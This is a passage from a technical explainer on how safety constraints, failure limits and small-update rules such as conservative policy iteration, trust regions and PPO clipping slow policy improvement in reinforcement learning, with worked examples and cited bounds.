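# Why tighter safety bounds can slow policy improvement in reinforcement learning

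## What is being limited, and how improvement is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Some errors do damage. A robot learning to walk will fall, and a fall can break a joint or hurt someone nearby. Conservative methods restrict the agent's updates or its exploration to guarantee something about safety or performance. Under such a restriction, the robot may need more practice before it walks well, or it may settle permanently on a slower gait. How much the restriction hinders improvement depends on which quantity the method restricts and how one measures improvement.

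### The decision problem

Theorists describe such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by its S states, A actions, table of transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor γ. For the robot, a state is a posture and the speed of each joint, and an action is a command to the motors. The transition table gives the chance of each next state after each command. At every time step, the robot earns a reward between 0 and 1, say for forward progress.

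A policy is the rule, usually random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value of a policy in state s is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts from s and keeps to the policy, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Since γ lies between 0 and 1, distant rewards count for less. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), measures roughly how far ahead rewards still matter. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps, and a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Because no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a value above 100.

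To improve its policy, the agent has to find actions that are better than the ones it usually takes. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better a is than the policy's average action in that state. For example, if the robot is tipping to the left, its policy might be worth 60 from there, while a quick sidestep followed by the usual policy is worth 62. The sidestep then has an advantage of 2, and a policy that takes it more often in that posture will score higher.

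### Adding a limit

In a plain MDP, a fall matters only through the reward the agent loses. A constrained MDP also limits a separate cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies a version in which each action has both a reward and a cost. The agent seeks the highest expected reward among policies whose expected total cost per episode (one attempt at the task) is at most b. If the only cost is 1 for a fall, and a fall ends the episode, the expected total cost equals the probability of falling. The limit b is then a failure limit χ, the highest probability of failure per episode that the designer allows, and a lower χ is stricter.

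The slack ζ, also known as the Slater constant, is how far the safest available policy stays inside the constraint. The smaller the slack, the harder the constraint is to meet. If the safest gait falls in 1% of episodes, a failure limit of 0.05 leaves a slack of 0.04. Tightening the limit to 0.02 cuts the slack to 0.01.

A common way to solve the problem is to put a price on cost. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, as if there were no constraint, and the algorithm then adjusts the price λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

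λ ← max(0, λ + β(cost − b))

With b = 0.05, a step size β of 10 and a current Lagrange multiplier of 2, the multiplier rises to 4 if the robot falls in 25% of episodes, so the next policy will do more to avoid falls. If the robot falls in only 1%, the multiplier drops to 1.6. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) uses the same scheme with the signs reversed, because its constraint is a second reward that must stay above a threshold.

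Such guarantees can differ in how strictly they enforce the constraint and in which policy they cover. Relaxed feasibility allows the returned policy to break the constraint by a small amount ε, while strict feasibility allows no violation. Vaswani and colleagues prove their guarantee for the mixture policy, a random draw from all the policies produced during training. This guarantee does not by itself cover the last iterate, the single policy in force when training stops.

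### Three kinds of limit and three prices

Many conservative methods cap the size of each update. Some blend two policies, so that the new policy follows a candidate with probability α, the mixing weight, and the old policy otherwise. Others use a trust region, which limits the divergence (a statistical measure of difference) between the old and new policies to at most δ. Either cap limits how much the robot's gait can change in each update, but enough small changes can still lead to any gait.

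A cap on failure or cost, such as χ or b, rules out some gaits. It may apply only to the final policy or to every policy the robot tries during training. In the second case, it also restricts what data the robot can collect. The robot seldom knows the true probability of a fall, so some methods train a safety critic, a function that estimates the probability of failure after an action.

The remaining kind of limit caps how far the learner's reward can fall below that of a baseline policy, a trusted existing policy that serves as a fallback or as the standard to beat. For the robot, the baseline could be a hand-programmed shuffle. The designer might require that the learner's total reward never drop below 90% of what the shuffle would have earned by then.

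Any of these limits can affect learning in three ways. Learning may take more iterations (rounds of updating the policy), it may take more experience, measured in samples or episodes, or it may end at a lower final return, which is the return of the best policy the constraint permits. Extra iterations hardly matter to an engineer with a good simulator and spare computing time, but every episode matters to an engineer with one physical robot. The rate of improvement is how fast the gap to the final return shrinks per update, per sample or per episode.

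A made-up example shows that the ceiling and the rate can change independently. A robot chooses one of three gaits each episode. Standing still earns 0, walking earns 80 and running earns 100, but running ends in a fall one time in five. The robot starts by standing still, knows all these numbers, and at each update shifts a share α of its policy towards the best permitted one. With a failure limit of 0.05, the best permitted policy runs in a quarter of the episodes and walks in the rest, for an average return of 85. (Vaswani and colleagues note that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random, which is never necessary without one.) The return of a blend is the weighted average of its parts' returns, so each update closes a share α of the remaining gap.

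| Restriction | α | Ceiling | Return after 7 updates | Updates to close 99% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 100 | 99.2 | 7 |
| Failure limit 0.05 | 0.5 | 85 | 84.3 | 7 |
| Small updates | 0.1 | 100 | 52.2 | 44 |

The failure limit lowers the final return by 15 points without requiring any extra updates. Small updates don't lower the final return, but training takes 37 more updates to reach it. After seven updates, the run with small updates has the lower return; from the nineteenth update onwards, the run with the failure limit does.

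The policy a method can reach is also separate from how fast it gets there in regularised methods, which add a bonus for keeping the policy random. Smirnova and Dohmatob (2019), in *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes*, point out that a fixed bonus generally leads to a different policy from the one that is best for the original reward. If the weight of the bonus shrinks to zero, the method can reach the original optimum again. The algorithm keeps its usual convergence rate if the weight is multiplied by a factor smaller than γ at each iteration, but if the weight shrinks more slowly, the algorithm converges only as fast as the weight does.

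### What log(1/ε), 1/ε and 1/ε² mean

Theory measures speed by counting how much work brings the learner within ε of the best possible value. Constants are tedious to track, so theorists write f = O(g) when f is at most some fixed multiple of g. They write Ω(g) for "at least some fixed multiple" and Θ(g) when both hold. A tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors have been dropped too. What remains is how the count grows as the target gets stricter:

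| Growth | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 1/ε | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The form log(1/ε) typically arises from geometric convergence, where every update multiplies the gap by a fixed factor below 1, so ten times the accuracy takes a fixed number of extra updates. The form 1/ε typically arises when the gap after T updates is of order 1/T. The form 1/ε² usually comes from noise, because the error of an average over n random samples shrinks like 1/√n, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data.

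The number of iterations also depends on the horizon. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which an algorithm repeats a one-step lookahead until its error falls below 0.01. This takes 6 iterations at γ = 0.5 (an effective horizon of 2), 59 at γ = 0.9 (a horizon of 10) and 847 at γ = 0.99 (a horizon of 100).

### Yardsticks from unconstrained learning

Judging a conservative method requires knowing what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves under the same assumptions. The usual standards are four results for problems with finitely many states and actions. The counts below use ε = 0.01 and either γ = 0.9 or episodes of H = 10 steps. The last two rows omit constants and logarithms.

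| Method or setting | What the learner has | Guarantee | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration | Exact values | log(gap at start/ε)/(1−γ) updates | 70 |
| Natural policy gradient | Exact gradients | 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates | 20,000 |
| Simulator | Samples from any state and action | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples | 10 million × SA |
| Online learning | Only its own episodes | SAH³/ε² episodes | 10 million × SA |

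Policy iteration computes Q exactly for the current policy and then switches, in every state, to the action with the highest Q. Bhandari and Russo (2020), in *On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs*, give a short proof of how fast it converges. From any state, taking the highest-Q action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. Taking the highest-Q action at every step, as the new policy does, is at least as good as taking it once. Even taking it once multiplies the largest gap to the optimal value in any state by γ or less, because the old policy's shortfall affects only what happens after the first step, which γ discounts. Each update therefore shrinks the gap by at least that factor. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, proved that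 no method in a broad family that includes policy iteration can guarantee a better factor in the early updates. This limit cannot hold for all updates, because policy iteration reaches an exactly optimal policy after finitely many.

Natural policy gradient moves more gently. In its simplest form it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × advantage/(1−γ)), with a step size η, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Good actions gain weight gradually. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that for any fixed η the gap after T updates is at most

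log(A)/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T)

when the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, starts out uniform and receives exact gradients. The number of states does not appear at all. With a large enough η the bound yields the 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates in the table.

In the simulator setting, the learner no longer knows the transition probabilities, but it can sample a random next state after any state and action. For the robot, the simulator is a physics program that can start from any posture. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that estimating the optimal Q takes on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved the same order for finding a near-optimal policy by the most basic method, estimating the transition table from samples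 and solving the resulting MDP. They also found gaps in the proof of the lower bound in the 2013 version of the Azar result. Their replacement determines the required number of samples up to a constant factor for learners that fix in advance how often to sample each state and action.

A physical robot, by contrast, must move into a posture before it can learn anything about it, and it earns poor rewards while it explores. The natural measure here is regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best permitted policy. The best algorithms keep regret over K episodes to the order of √(SAH³K), and Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same order. When regret grows like √K, the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. Chen and colleagues use this to convert regret into a number of episodes. If one of the K policies is chosen at random, its expected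 gap is the average loss, √(SAH³/K), which drops to ε once K reaches SAH³/ε².

### When a worse guarantee means slower learning

Nearly all of these figures are upper bounds, meaning that the learner is guaranteed to need no more than that many updates or samples, and may need far fewer. The constant in Zurek and Chen's theorem is 37², or 1,369. For a robot with 1,000 states and 10 actions, at 95% confidence and with γ and ε as in the table, their formula gives about 200 billion samples for each state-action pair, which should not be taken as a forecast of how many the robot would need.

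The guarantee for natural policy gradient can be much weaker than the method's actual performance. As η grows without limit, the update becomes policy iteration, which at γ = 0.9 has a gap of at most 0.0003 after 100 updates. The bound of Agarwal and colleagues also covers this case, but it only limits the gap to 1. Bhandari and Russo trace the update counts of 1/ε and 1/ε² in the earlier literature to analyses that assumed small steps. Nanda and Chen (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, proved geometric convergence for step sizes that double at each update. For the case in the table, their bound is 139 updates, compared with 20,000 under the old one. A conservative method with a guarantee of, say, 5,000 updates would therefore look fast compared with the old bound but slow compared with the new one.

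A larger upper bound for a restricted method is weak evidence that the restriction slows learning, because the proof may just be looser. Proving a slowdown requires a lower bound showing that the restricted learner needs at least a certain number of updates or samples on some problem, and that number must exceed the most the unrestricted learner needs. If the restricted method's lower bound also matches its upper bound, the size of the slowdown is known as well. Even then, the result concerns the hardest problems of a given size. In problems with a single state, for instance, Chen and colleagues show that a standard exploration method has regret of order √T over T rounds in the worst case, but only of order log T when the best action is clearly better than the rest.

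Simplex policy iteration, an old variant of policy iteration, changes the action in only one state per update, which is a severe cap on update size. According to *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013), it needs at most n·log(n·Vmax/ε)/(1−γ) updates to get within ε of the optimal value, where n is the number of states and Vmax is the largest possible value. Ordinary policy iteration needs at most log(Vmax/ε)/(1−γ). With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9, Vmax = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is about 138,000 updates against 70. These are upper bounds, and the larger one might be loose, so they don't prove that the cap slows learning. But if the 1,000 states do not affect one another and the initial policy chooses badly in all of them, the simplex version takes 1,000 updates to correct them all, while the ordinary version takes one. The cap therefore slows learning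 on this problem by a factor of 1,000. The example doesn't show whether any problem forces the simplex version to take anywhere near 138,000 updates.

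## Small policy updates: guaranteed improvement at the price of more steps

Small updates add no safety when the learner knows the exact action values (Q), because ordinary policy iteration never makes the policy worse. A robot that learns from experience has only estimates of Q, so switching fully to the actions that look best can make its policy worse. Conservative policy iteration avoids this by moving only a small part of the way toward those actions, and the proof that this is safe also shows why it is slow.

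### How a greedy switch goes wrong

Suppose the robot has only two postures, upright and leaning, and γ = 0.99. Its current policy takes short steps when upright. Each earns a reward of 0.5 and tips the robot into a lean 1% of the time. When leaning, it takes a recovery step, which earns nothing and always brings the robot upright. The policy's value from the upright posture is 49.5.

When the robot is upright, a long stride earns 0.7 but tips the robot 20% of the time, for an advantage of 0.11. When it is leaning, a long stride earns nothing and leaves it leaning 80% of the time, for an advantage of −0.39. But the robot has seldom leaned, so its estimates for that posture are poor, and they favour the long stride there too. The greedy policy therefore takes long strides in both postures.

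The greedy policy always strides, so the robot spends about half its time leaning, and the policy is worth only 35.9. It looks like an improvement because its average advantage, 0.10, is taken over the postures the robot visits now, and the robot now leans only 1% of the time. With exact values, the greedy policy would have kept the recovery step and been worth 58.4.

Kakade and Langford (2002) recall in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that if every state's estimated value is within e of the truth, switching to the greedy policy lowers no state's value by more than 2γe/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, errors of 0.1 allow a loss of up to 19.8 in a setting where no policy's value can exceed 100.

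### The performance difference lemma

The exact effect of changing policies follows from a result in the same paper, the performance difference lemma. Let J be the value of a policy averaged over starting states. Then

J(new) − J(old) = (average advantage of the new policy's actions)/(1−γ)

where the advantages are those of the old policy and the average runs over the states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted.

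Along a run of the new policy, the advantage of each action is, on average, r + γV(next state) − V(current state), where V is the old policy's value. The proof takes the discounted sum of these terms, in which every V cancels except the first, leaving the new policy's total discounted reward minus the old policy's value at the start.

For the striding robot, the average advantage over the postures that the new policy visits is −0.136, and dividing by 0.01 gives the loss of 13.6. Before the switch, though, the robot has data only on the postures that the old policy visits. The average advantage over those is 0.10, which predicts a gain of 10. This is called the first-order estimate because it is accurate for very small changes. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that small updates are appealing because similar policies visit similar states, so the old policy's Q predicts the new policy's performance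 well.

### How far is it safe to move?

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration mixes the greedy candidate into the old policy. At every time step, the robot independently picks the candidate with probability α, the mixing weight, and the old policy otherwise. Let m be the candidate's mean advantage over the states the old policy visits, and let M be the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any state.

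The old policy's average advantage over itself is zero, so the expected advantage of the mixture in any state is α times the candidate's. Until the robot first takes an action from the candidate, it visits states exactly as the old policy would. By step t, it has taken at least one such action with probability at most αt. After that it may be in unfamiliar states, where the candidate's advantage could be −M when the old data suggested +M, an error of 2M. The error at step t is therefore at most α × αt × 2M, discounted by γ^t. The sum of tγ^t over all steps is γ/(1−γ)², so

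J(new) − J(old) ≥ αm/(1−γ) − 2γMα²/(1−γ)²

The gain is linear in α and the penalty is quadratic, so a small enough α always helps if m is positive. The right-hand side is largest at

α = (1−γ)m/(4γM), which guarantees a gain of m²/(8γM)

Kakade and Langford write these formulas slightly differently because they multiply all values by 1−γ, so that no advantage exceeds the largest reward R. They obtain α = (1−γ)m/(4R) and a gain of m²/(8R).

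For the striding robot, m is about 0.1. If its designer knows only that M is at most 1, the safe mixing weight is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.0013. The table compares this weight with larger ones. Its third column uses Kakade and Langford's full bound, whose penalty nearly equals the one above at the safe weight but is a hundred times smaller at α = 1.

| Mixing weight α | First-order estimate | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
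|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | +0.0025 | +0.0013 | +0.0025 |
| 0.01 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| 0.37 | +3.7 | −68 | +2.1 |
| 1 | +10 | −188 | −13.6 |

The guarantee is positive only for α below about 0.0005. The best weight for this robot is about 0.37, roughly 1,500 times the safe weight. If the designer knew only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, M could be as large as 100, and the safe weight would drop to 0.0000025.

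Progress at the safe weight is actually slow, not just underestimated by a loose proof. The error term can raise or lower the gain, so the actual gain per update lies between m²/(8γM) and three times that. With m = 0.1 and M = 1, no update at the safe weight can gain more than 0.0038. If every new candidate had these values of m and M, a gain of 10 points would take between 2,600 and 7,900 updates.

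The safe weight may be far too small for a given problem, as it is for the striding robot. But Kakade and Langford state, without giving the example, that a two-state problem attains their full bound for every α. A designer who wants a larger step guaranteed for every problem therefore needs more information than m, M and γ.

In the full algorithm, the learner obtains a candidate policy and estimates its average advantage, m, from samples. If the estimate is below a threshold of order ε, the learner stops. Otherwise it mixes the candidate into the current policy and repeats. In Kakade and Langford's rescaled units, each update gains at least ε²/(72R) with high probability. No policy is worth more than R, so the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² updates, regardless of the number of states. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 720,000 updates.

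Each of these updates also needs on the order of 1/ε² sampled runs, up to a logarithmic factor, which brings the total to about 1/ε⁴. *Variance-reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) lowers the order to 1/ε³ by reducing the noise in the estimates. It aims for a local optimum, a policy that small mixing steps can hardly improve.

### From mixtures to trust regions

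Neural-network policies are rarely mixtures. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any pair of policies by replacing α with the total variation distance. In a given state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. If one policy takes a long step with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.4, and both otherwise take a short step, the distance is 0.1. One can sample the two policies' actions jointly so that they differ only 10% of the time, which is why the distance can replace α.

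Their penalty is 4γM/(1−γ)² times the square of the largest distance between the two policies in any state, where M is now the largest advantage of any single action. The squared distance is never more than the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. The penalty can therefore use the largest KL divergence in place of the squared distance, with the same coefficient.

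At γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the coefficient is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396. The first-order estimate cannot exceed M/(1−γ), or 100, so the bound cannot guarantee any improvement once the divergence passes 0.0025.

The horizon 1/(1−γ) enters twice, because a longer horizon lets an advantage affect more future steps and also gives the robot more time to drift into unfamiliar states. The next table changes only the horizon, keeping m = 0.1 and M = 1.

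| γ | Horizon | First-order gain of a full switch | Safe α | Guaranteed gain | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 0.00025 | 0.0013 | 39,600 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.000025 | 0.0013 | 4.0 million |

When the horizon is ten times as long, the possible gain is ten times as large, but the guaranteed gain hardly changes. The guaranteed gain, as a fraction of the possible gain, therefore falls to about a tenth of what it was.

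*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tightened the bound by replacing the largest distance in any state with the average distance over the states the old policy visits. The penalty is 2γM/(1−γ)² times this average, where M is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. M usually shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, so the penalty usually falls faster than linearly with the average distance. The paper also proves a similar bound on how much a separate cost can rise.

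*Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) also replaces the largest distance with an average and keeps the square, assuming that the starting distribution gives every state a probability well above zero. It leaves a constant unspecified, so it is unclear whether the horizon matters less.

Schulman and colleagues write that the theoretical penalty would make steps "very small", and Achiam and colleagues call the penalties "quite steep" when γ is close to 1. Both groups judged the guaranteed steps too small to use, so their practical algorithms drop the penalty and maximise the first-order estimate inside a trust region, where the average KL divergence is at most δ. The engineer chooses δ, and larger values allow faster learning.

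This choice gives up the guarantee of improvement. What remains, as Achiam and colleagues prove, is a limit on the loss from one update:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ −√(2δ)·γM/(1−γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the permitted loss is 1,400 points on a scale that ends at 100, so the bound provides no useful guarantee. Limiting the loss to one point would require a δ of about 0.000000005. Schulman and colleagues nevertheless report that their algorithm tends to improve steadily in practice, on tasks including simulated walking and Atari games. Research on language models still starts from the same bound, as in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026).

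### Safe steps for policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises J fastest. The engineer chooses the step size η, which is how far to move at each update, and the batch size, which is how many episodes to run before each update. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) note that earlier work on guaranteed improvement concentrated on the step size, and they considered the batch size as well.

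The same three researchers later extended the theory to a wide class of policies. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, start from the fact that the gradient of J cannot change faster than some rate L as the parameters move. A step of size η along the exact gradient g then gains at least

η‖g‖² − η²L‖g‖²/2

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. As with mixtures, the gain is linear in the step and the penalty quadratic. The best guaranteed step is 1/L, and it gains at least ‖g‖²/(2L).

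The formula for L contains the largest reward, the horizon and three constants that describe how sharply the action probabilities respond to the parameters. If the largest reward and all three constants equal 1, L is 2,000 at γ = 0.9 and 2,000,000 at γ = 0.99. Making the horizon ten times as long therefore makes the safe step a thousand times smaller. The guaranteed gain may shrink by less, because gradients can also be larger when the horizon is long.

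Guaranteeing improvement also takes more data when the gradient is estimated from sampled episodes. Suppose that, with N episodes per update, the estimated gradient g is within c/√N of the true one at the chosen confidence level. Papini and colleagues can guarantee improvement only if g is longer than c/√N, so N must exceed (c/‖g‖)². The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches an optimum, and when it is a tenth as long, each update needs a hundred times as many episodes. Under the simplest of their error bounds, cutting the permitted chance of a harmful update from 5% to 1% multiplies the required batch size by five.

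Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, in *Adaptive Step–Size for Policy Gradient Methods*, measured how many updates policy gradient needs with a step size that guarantees improvement. In their small control problem, the agent pushes a number towards zero, and its reward falls with both the number's distance from zero and the size of the push. The push is random, with mean θ times the current number and standard deviation σ, and the agent learns θ. They derived the step size from the penalty in safe policy iteration, which grows with the squared distance between the policies. The table gives the number of updates needed to bring θ within 0.01 of its optimum with exact gradients and γ = 0.95.

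| Policy noise σ | Fixed step 0.00001 | Fixed step 0.0001 | Guaranteed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17,138 | 1,675 | 24,106 |
| 1 | 5,120 | 499 | 3,279 |
| 2 | 1,287 | diverges | 598 |

At σ = 0.5, the guaranteed step is 14 times slower than the better fixed step, but at σ = 2 it is twice as fast as the best fixed step that converged. When the policy is noisier, a change in θ shifts the action probabilities less, so the bound permits larger steps. Gradients also grow with the noise, which makes fixed steps riskier. The researchers tried fixed steps only in powers of ten, so a carefully tuned step between 0.00001 and 0.0001 might have been faster than the guaranteed step at σ = 2 as well, though finding it would have meant risking divergence.

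With sampled gradients, the guarantee stopped learning before the policy reached the optimum. In a second experiment with γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, Pirotta and colleagues started from θ = 0 and ran the method until the safe step shrank to zero, which happens when the error margin is at least as large as the gradient estimate. The standard solution for problems of this type puts the optimum near −0.59. With 10,000 episodes per update and a basic gradient estimator, learning stopped at −0.003. With 500,000 episodes per update and a less noisy estimator, it stopped at −0.456 after 83,983 updates, which took about 42 billion episodes even though the problem has only one parameter.

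Progress can be very slow even when gradients are exact and every step is guaranteed to improve the policy. Kakade and Langford describe a two-state problem in which the learner initially spends 20% of its time in the second state. Staying in the first state more often raises its reward immediately, but it then visits the second state less and has less to gain from learning there. Its share of time in the second state falls to about one in ten million, and the average reward hardly changes for a very long time. Conservative policy iteration avoids this problem by restarting episodes from a range of states the designer chooses, which is easy in a simulator but not with a physical robot.

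### What the extra updates buy

In conservative policy iteration, the extra updates give a better guarantee for the final policy as well as safety along the way. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares conservative policy iteration with approximate policy iteration, which uses estimated values to switch fully to a greedy policy at every update. In both methods, ε is the average amount by which the learned choice of actions falls short of the truly greedy one.

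The average error depends on which states the learner samples. If the robot trains mostly on upright postures, a small average error can hide large errors in crouched postures, which matter if the best gait uses them often. The concentrability coefficient measures this mismatch between the training states and the states the best policy visits. For conservative policy iteration, it is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the learner samples it for training. If the robot crouches 20% of the time under the best policy but in only 1% of its training samples, the coefficient is at least 20.

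The coefficient for approximate policy iteration is harder to keep small because the learner's sampling has to cover every state that any sequence of policies could reach, including terrible policies. Scherrer's *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2018) gives an example with infinitely many actions, each leading from the starting state to a different next state. No sampling distribution can give all those states a probability above some fixed minimum, so the coefficient is infinite. For conservative policy iteration, the coefficient is 1 if the designer samples states in proportion to how often the best policy visits them. Scherrer calls the conservative method's guarantee arbitrarily better because its coefficient can be finite when the one for approximate policy iteration is infinite, but the reverse never happens.

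In a finite version of the example, suppose the robot's first action puts it permanently into one of 1,000 postures, with γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01. No policy can then have a value above 10. The coefficient for approximate policy iteration is about 1,000 at best, and its guarantee only limits the gap to the optimum to about 1,000, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 10. With well-chosen sampling, conservative policy iteration guarantees a gap of at most 2.

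Scherrer limits the number of updates to order 1/ε² for conservative policy iteration and log(1/ε) for approximate policy iteration. With the explicit constants from his longer analysis, the limits in this example are 65 million and 70 updates. These are upper limits, but Scherrer also calls the conservative method "very slow" in practice because its theoretical mixing weight is so small. He recommends trying several weights at each update or fixing α at a value such as 0.1, which works well in practice. The fixed weight lowers the limit to about 700 updates, but his proof for it uses a worse coefficient and does not show that every update improves the policy.

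### A fast method with nearly the same guarantee

This trade-off between speed and the quality of the final guarantee does not always hold. Scherrer's 2014 paper describes PSDP∞, a method adapted from an older algorithm called policy search by dynamic programming. PSDP∞ has nearly the same guarantee as conservative policy iteration but needs only on the order of log(1/ε) updates.

PSDP∞ learns rules for choosing actions, starting with the last action and working backwards. It learns the first rule as if nothing follows the action. It then learns a rule for the action before that, assuming that the robot will use the first rule next. After k updates, the robot has k rules. It uses the newest for one action, then the second newest, and so on down to the oldest, after which it can start again from the newest.

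Each rule is fully greedy, with no mixing. A bad rule does limited harm because the robot uses it for only one time step, so it cannot keep steering the robot into states where the same rule fails again. Each update also pushes older rules one step further into the future, where discounting reduces their effect. The guarantee has the same favourable coefficient as conservative policy iteration and is worse only by a factor of log(1/ε).

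The drawback of PSDP∞ is its memory use, because the robot has to store every rule. In the example with γ = 0.9, that is about 70 rules. At γ = 0.99, with values up to 100 and the same ε, it is over 900, and if each rule is a large neural network, each could require another full copy of the weights. Conservative policy iteration also has to store all its past candidates, and may have far more of them. Scherrer describes a compromise that keeps only the latest m rules and cycles through them, where the engineer chooses m. With m = 1 it is approximate policy iteration, and larger values give better guarantees.

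PSDP∞ cannot replace conservative policy iteration in every use. Scherrer's result for PSDP∞ limits how far the final plan falls short of the optimum, while Kakade and Langford also guarantee that each policy improves on the last. An engineer may need this second guarantee if a physical robot runs every intermediate policy, but can do without it when training in a simulator and deploying only the final policy.

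### When the values come from a neural network

All the safe weights so far depend on knowing the old policy's advantages accurately. Large problems have too many states for that, so practical methods use function approximation, in which a neural network or a weighted sum of features estimates Q for all states at once. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues point out in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) that the original guarantees often fail in this setting. A method that computes its mixing weight from wrong advantages may make the policy worse even if the weight is small.

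Reliable policy iteration changes how the learner estimates values. At each update, it picks the estimate furthest from the previous one, while letting no value fall below its previous estimate or exceed the reward of the next step plus the discounted estimate for what follows. If the starting estimate also respects that upper limit, every later estimate stays at or below the policy's true value. A greedy update may still lower the true value, but not below the estimate, which never decreases.

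The conservative variant estimates values in the same way and mixes policies as Kakade and Langford do. Eshwar and colleagues extend the performance difference lemma to approximate values and choose the α that maximises the resulting lower bound, which accounts for estimation error. They bound the change in performance at each update and prove that the gap to the optimum approaches a neighbourhood of its limiting value, which need not be zero, at a rate of order 1/k after k updates. This guarantee is weaker than the geometric convergence of exact policy iteration.

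The conservative variant showed no clear advantage in experiments. Eshwar and colleagues tested both variants on inventory control, where a shop decides how much stock to order, and on chain walk, where an agent moves along a row of states and rewards are sparse. The paper's introduction describes the conservative variant as slower on chain walk but often better at the end. But its conclusion reports that the greedy variant had the highest average final performance on both tasks and the highest average over all of training. The conservative variant came close on chain walk. On inventory control its results varied more, and some of its runs beat the greedy variant.

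Caution about values may slow learning less than caution about policy changes. In CartPole experiments from the same project, an agent learns to balance a pole on a cart. The researchers took DQN, a standard method that learns Q with a neural network, and replaced its training objective with an approximate version of their own. Over 25 runs, the modified learner solved the task after 14,810 time steps on average, against 30,140 for the original DQN. Its estimates stayed below the true values 99% of the time, compared with 23% for DQN. PPO, a widely used successor to trust region policy optimization, needed 14,820 steps.

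Reliable policy iteration can also stop improving. Learning stagnates if the network or feature set cannot represent any estimate that is higher than the current one and meets both conditions, even if a better policy exists. Eshwar and colleagues regard this as a consequence of enforcing reliability, since the same conditions block harmful updates. The robot can therefore keep a slow gait however long it trains.

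## Limits on policy change in language-model training

Developers also limit policy updates when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The guaranteed step sizes are even less usable here than for the robot, so developers set the limits by trial and error and have to run experiments to measure how much those limits slow policy improvement.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one response. For a maths problem, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward arrives only at the end, and developers usually don't discount it, so γ = 1.

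### Clipping the probability ratio

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. The two can differ even earlier, because separate programs generate the responses and train the model, and they round numbers differently. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the worst case occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used, shifting a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

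PPO (proximal policy optimization) tracks such changes with the probability ratio r, a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises

min( r·A, clip(r, 1−w, 1+w)·A )

where clip moves r to the nearest value in the range and w is often 0.2. If the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability pays off only until r reaches 1.2. If it is negative, lowering the probability pays off only until r falls to 0.8. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but updates made for other tokens can still push r out of the range.

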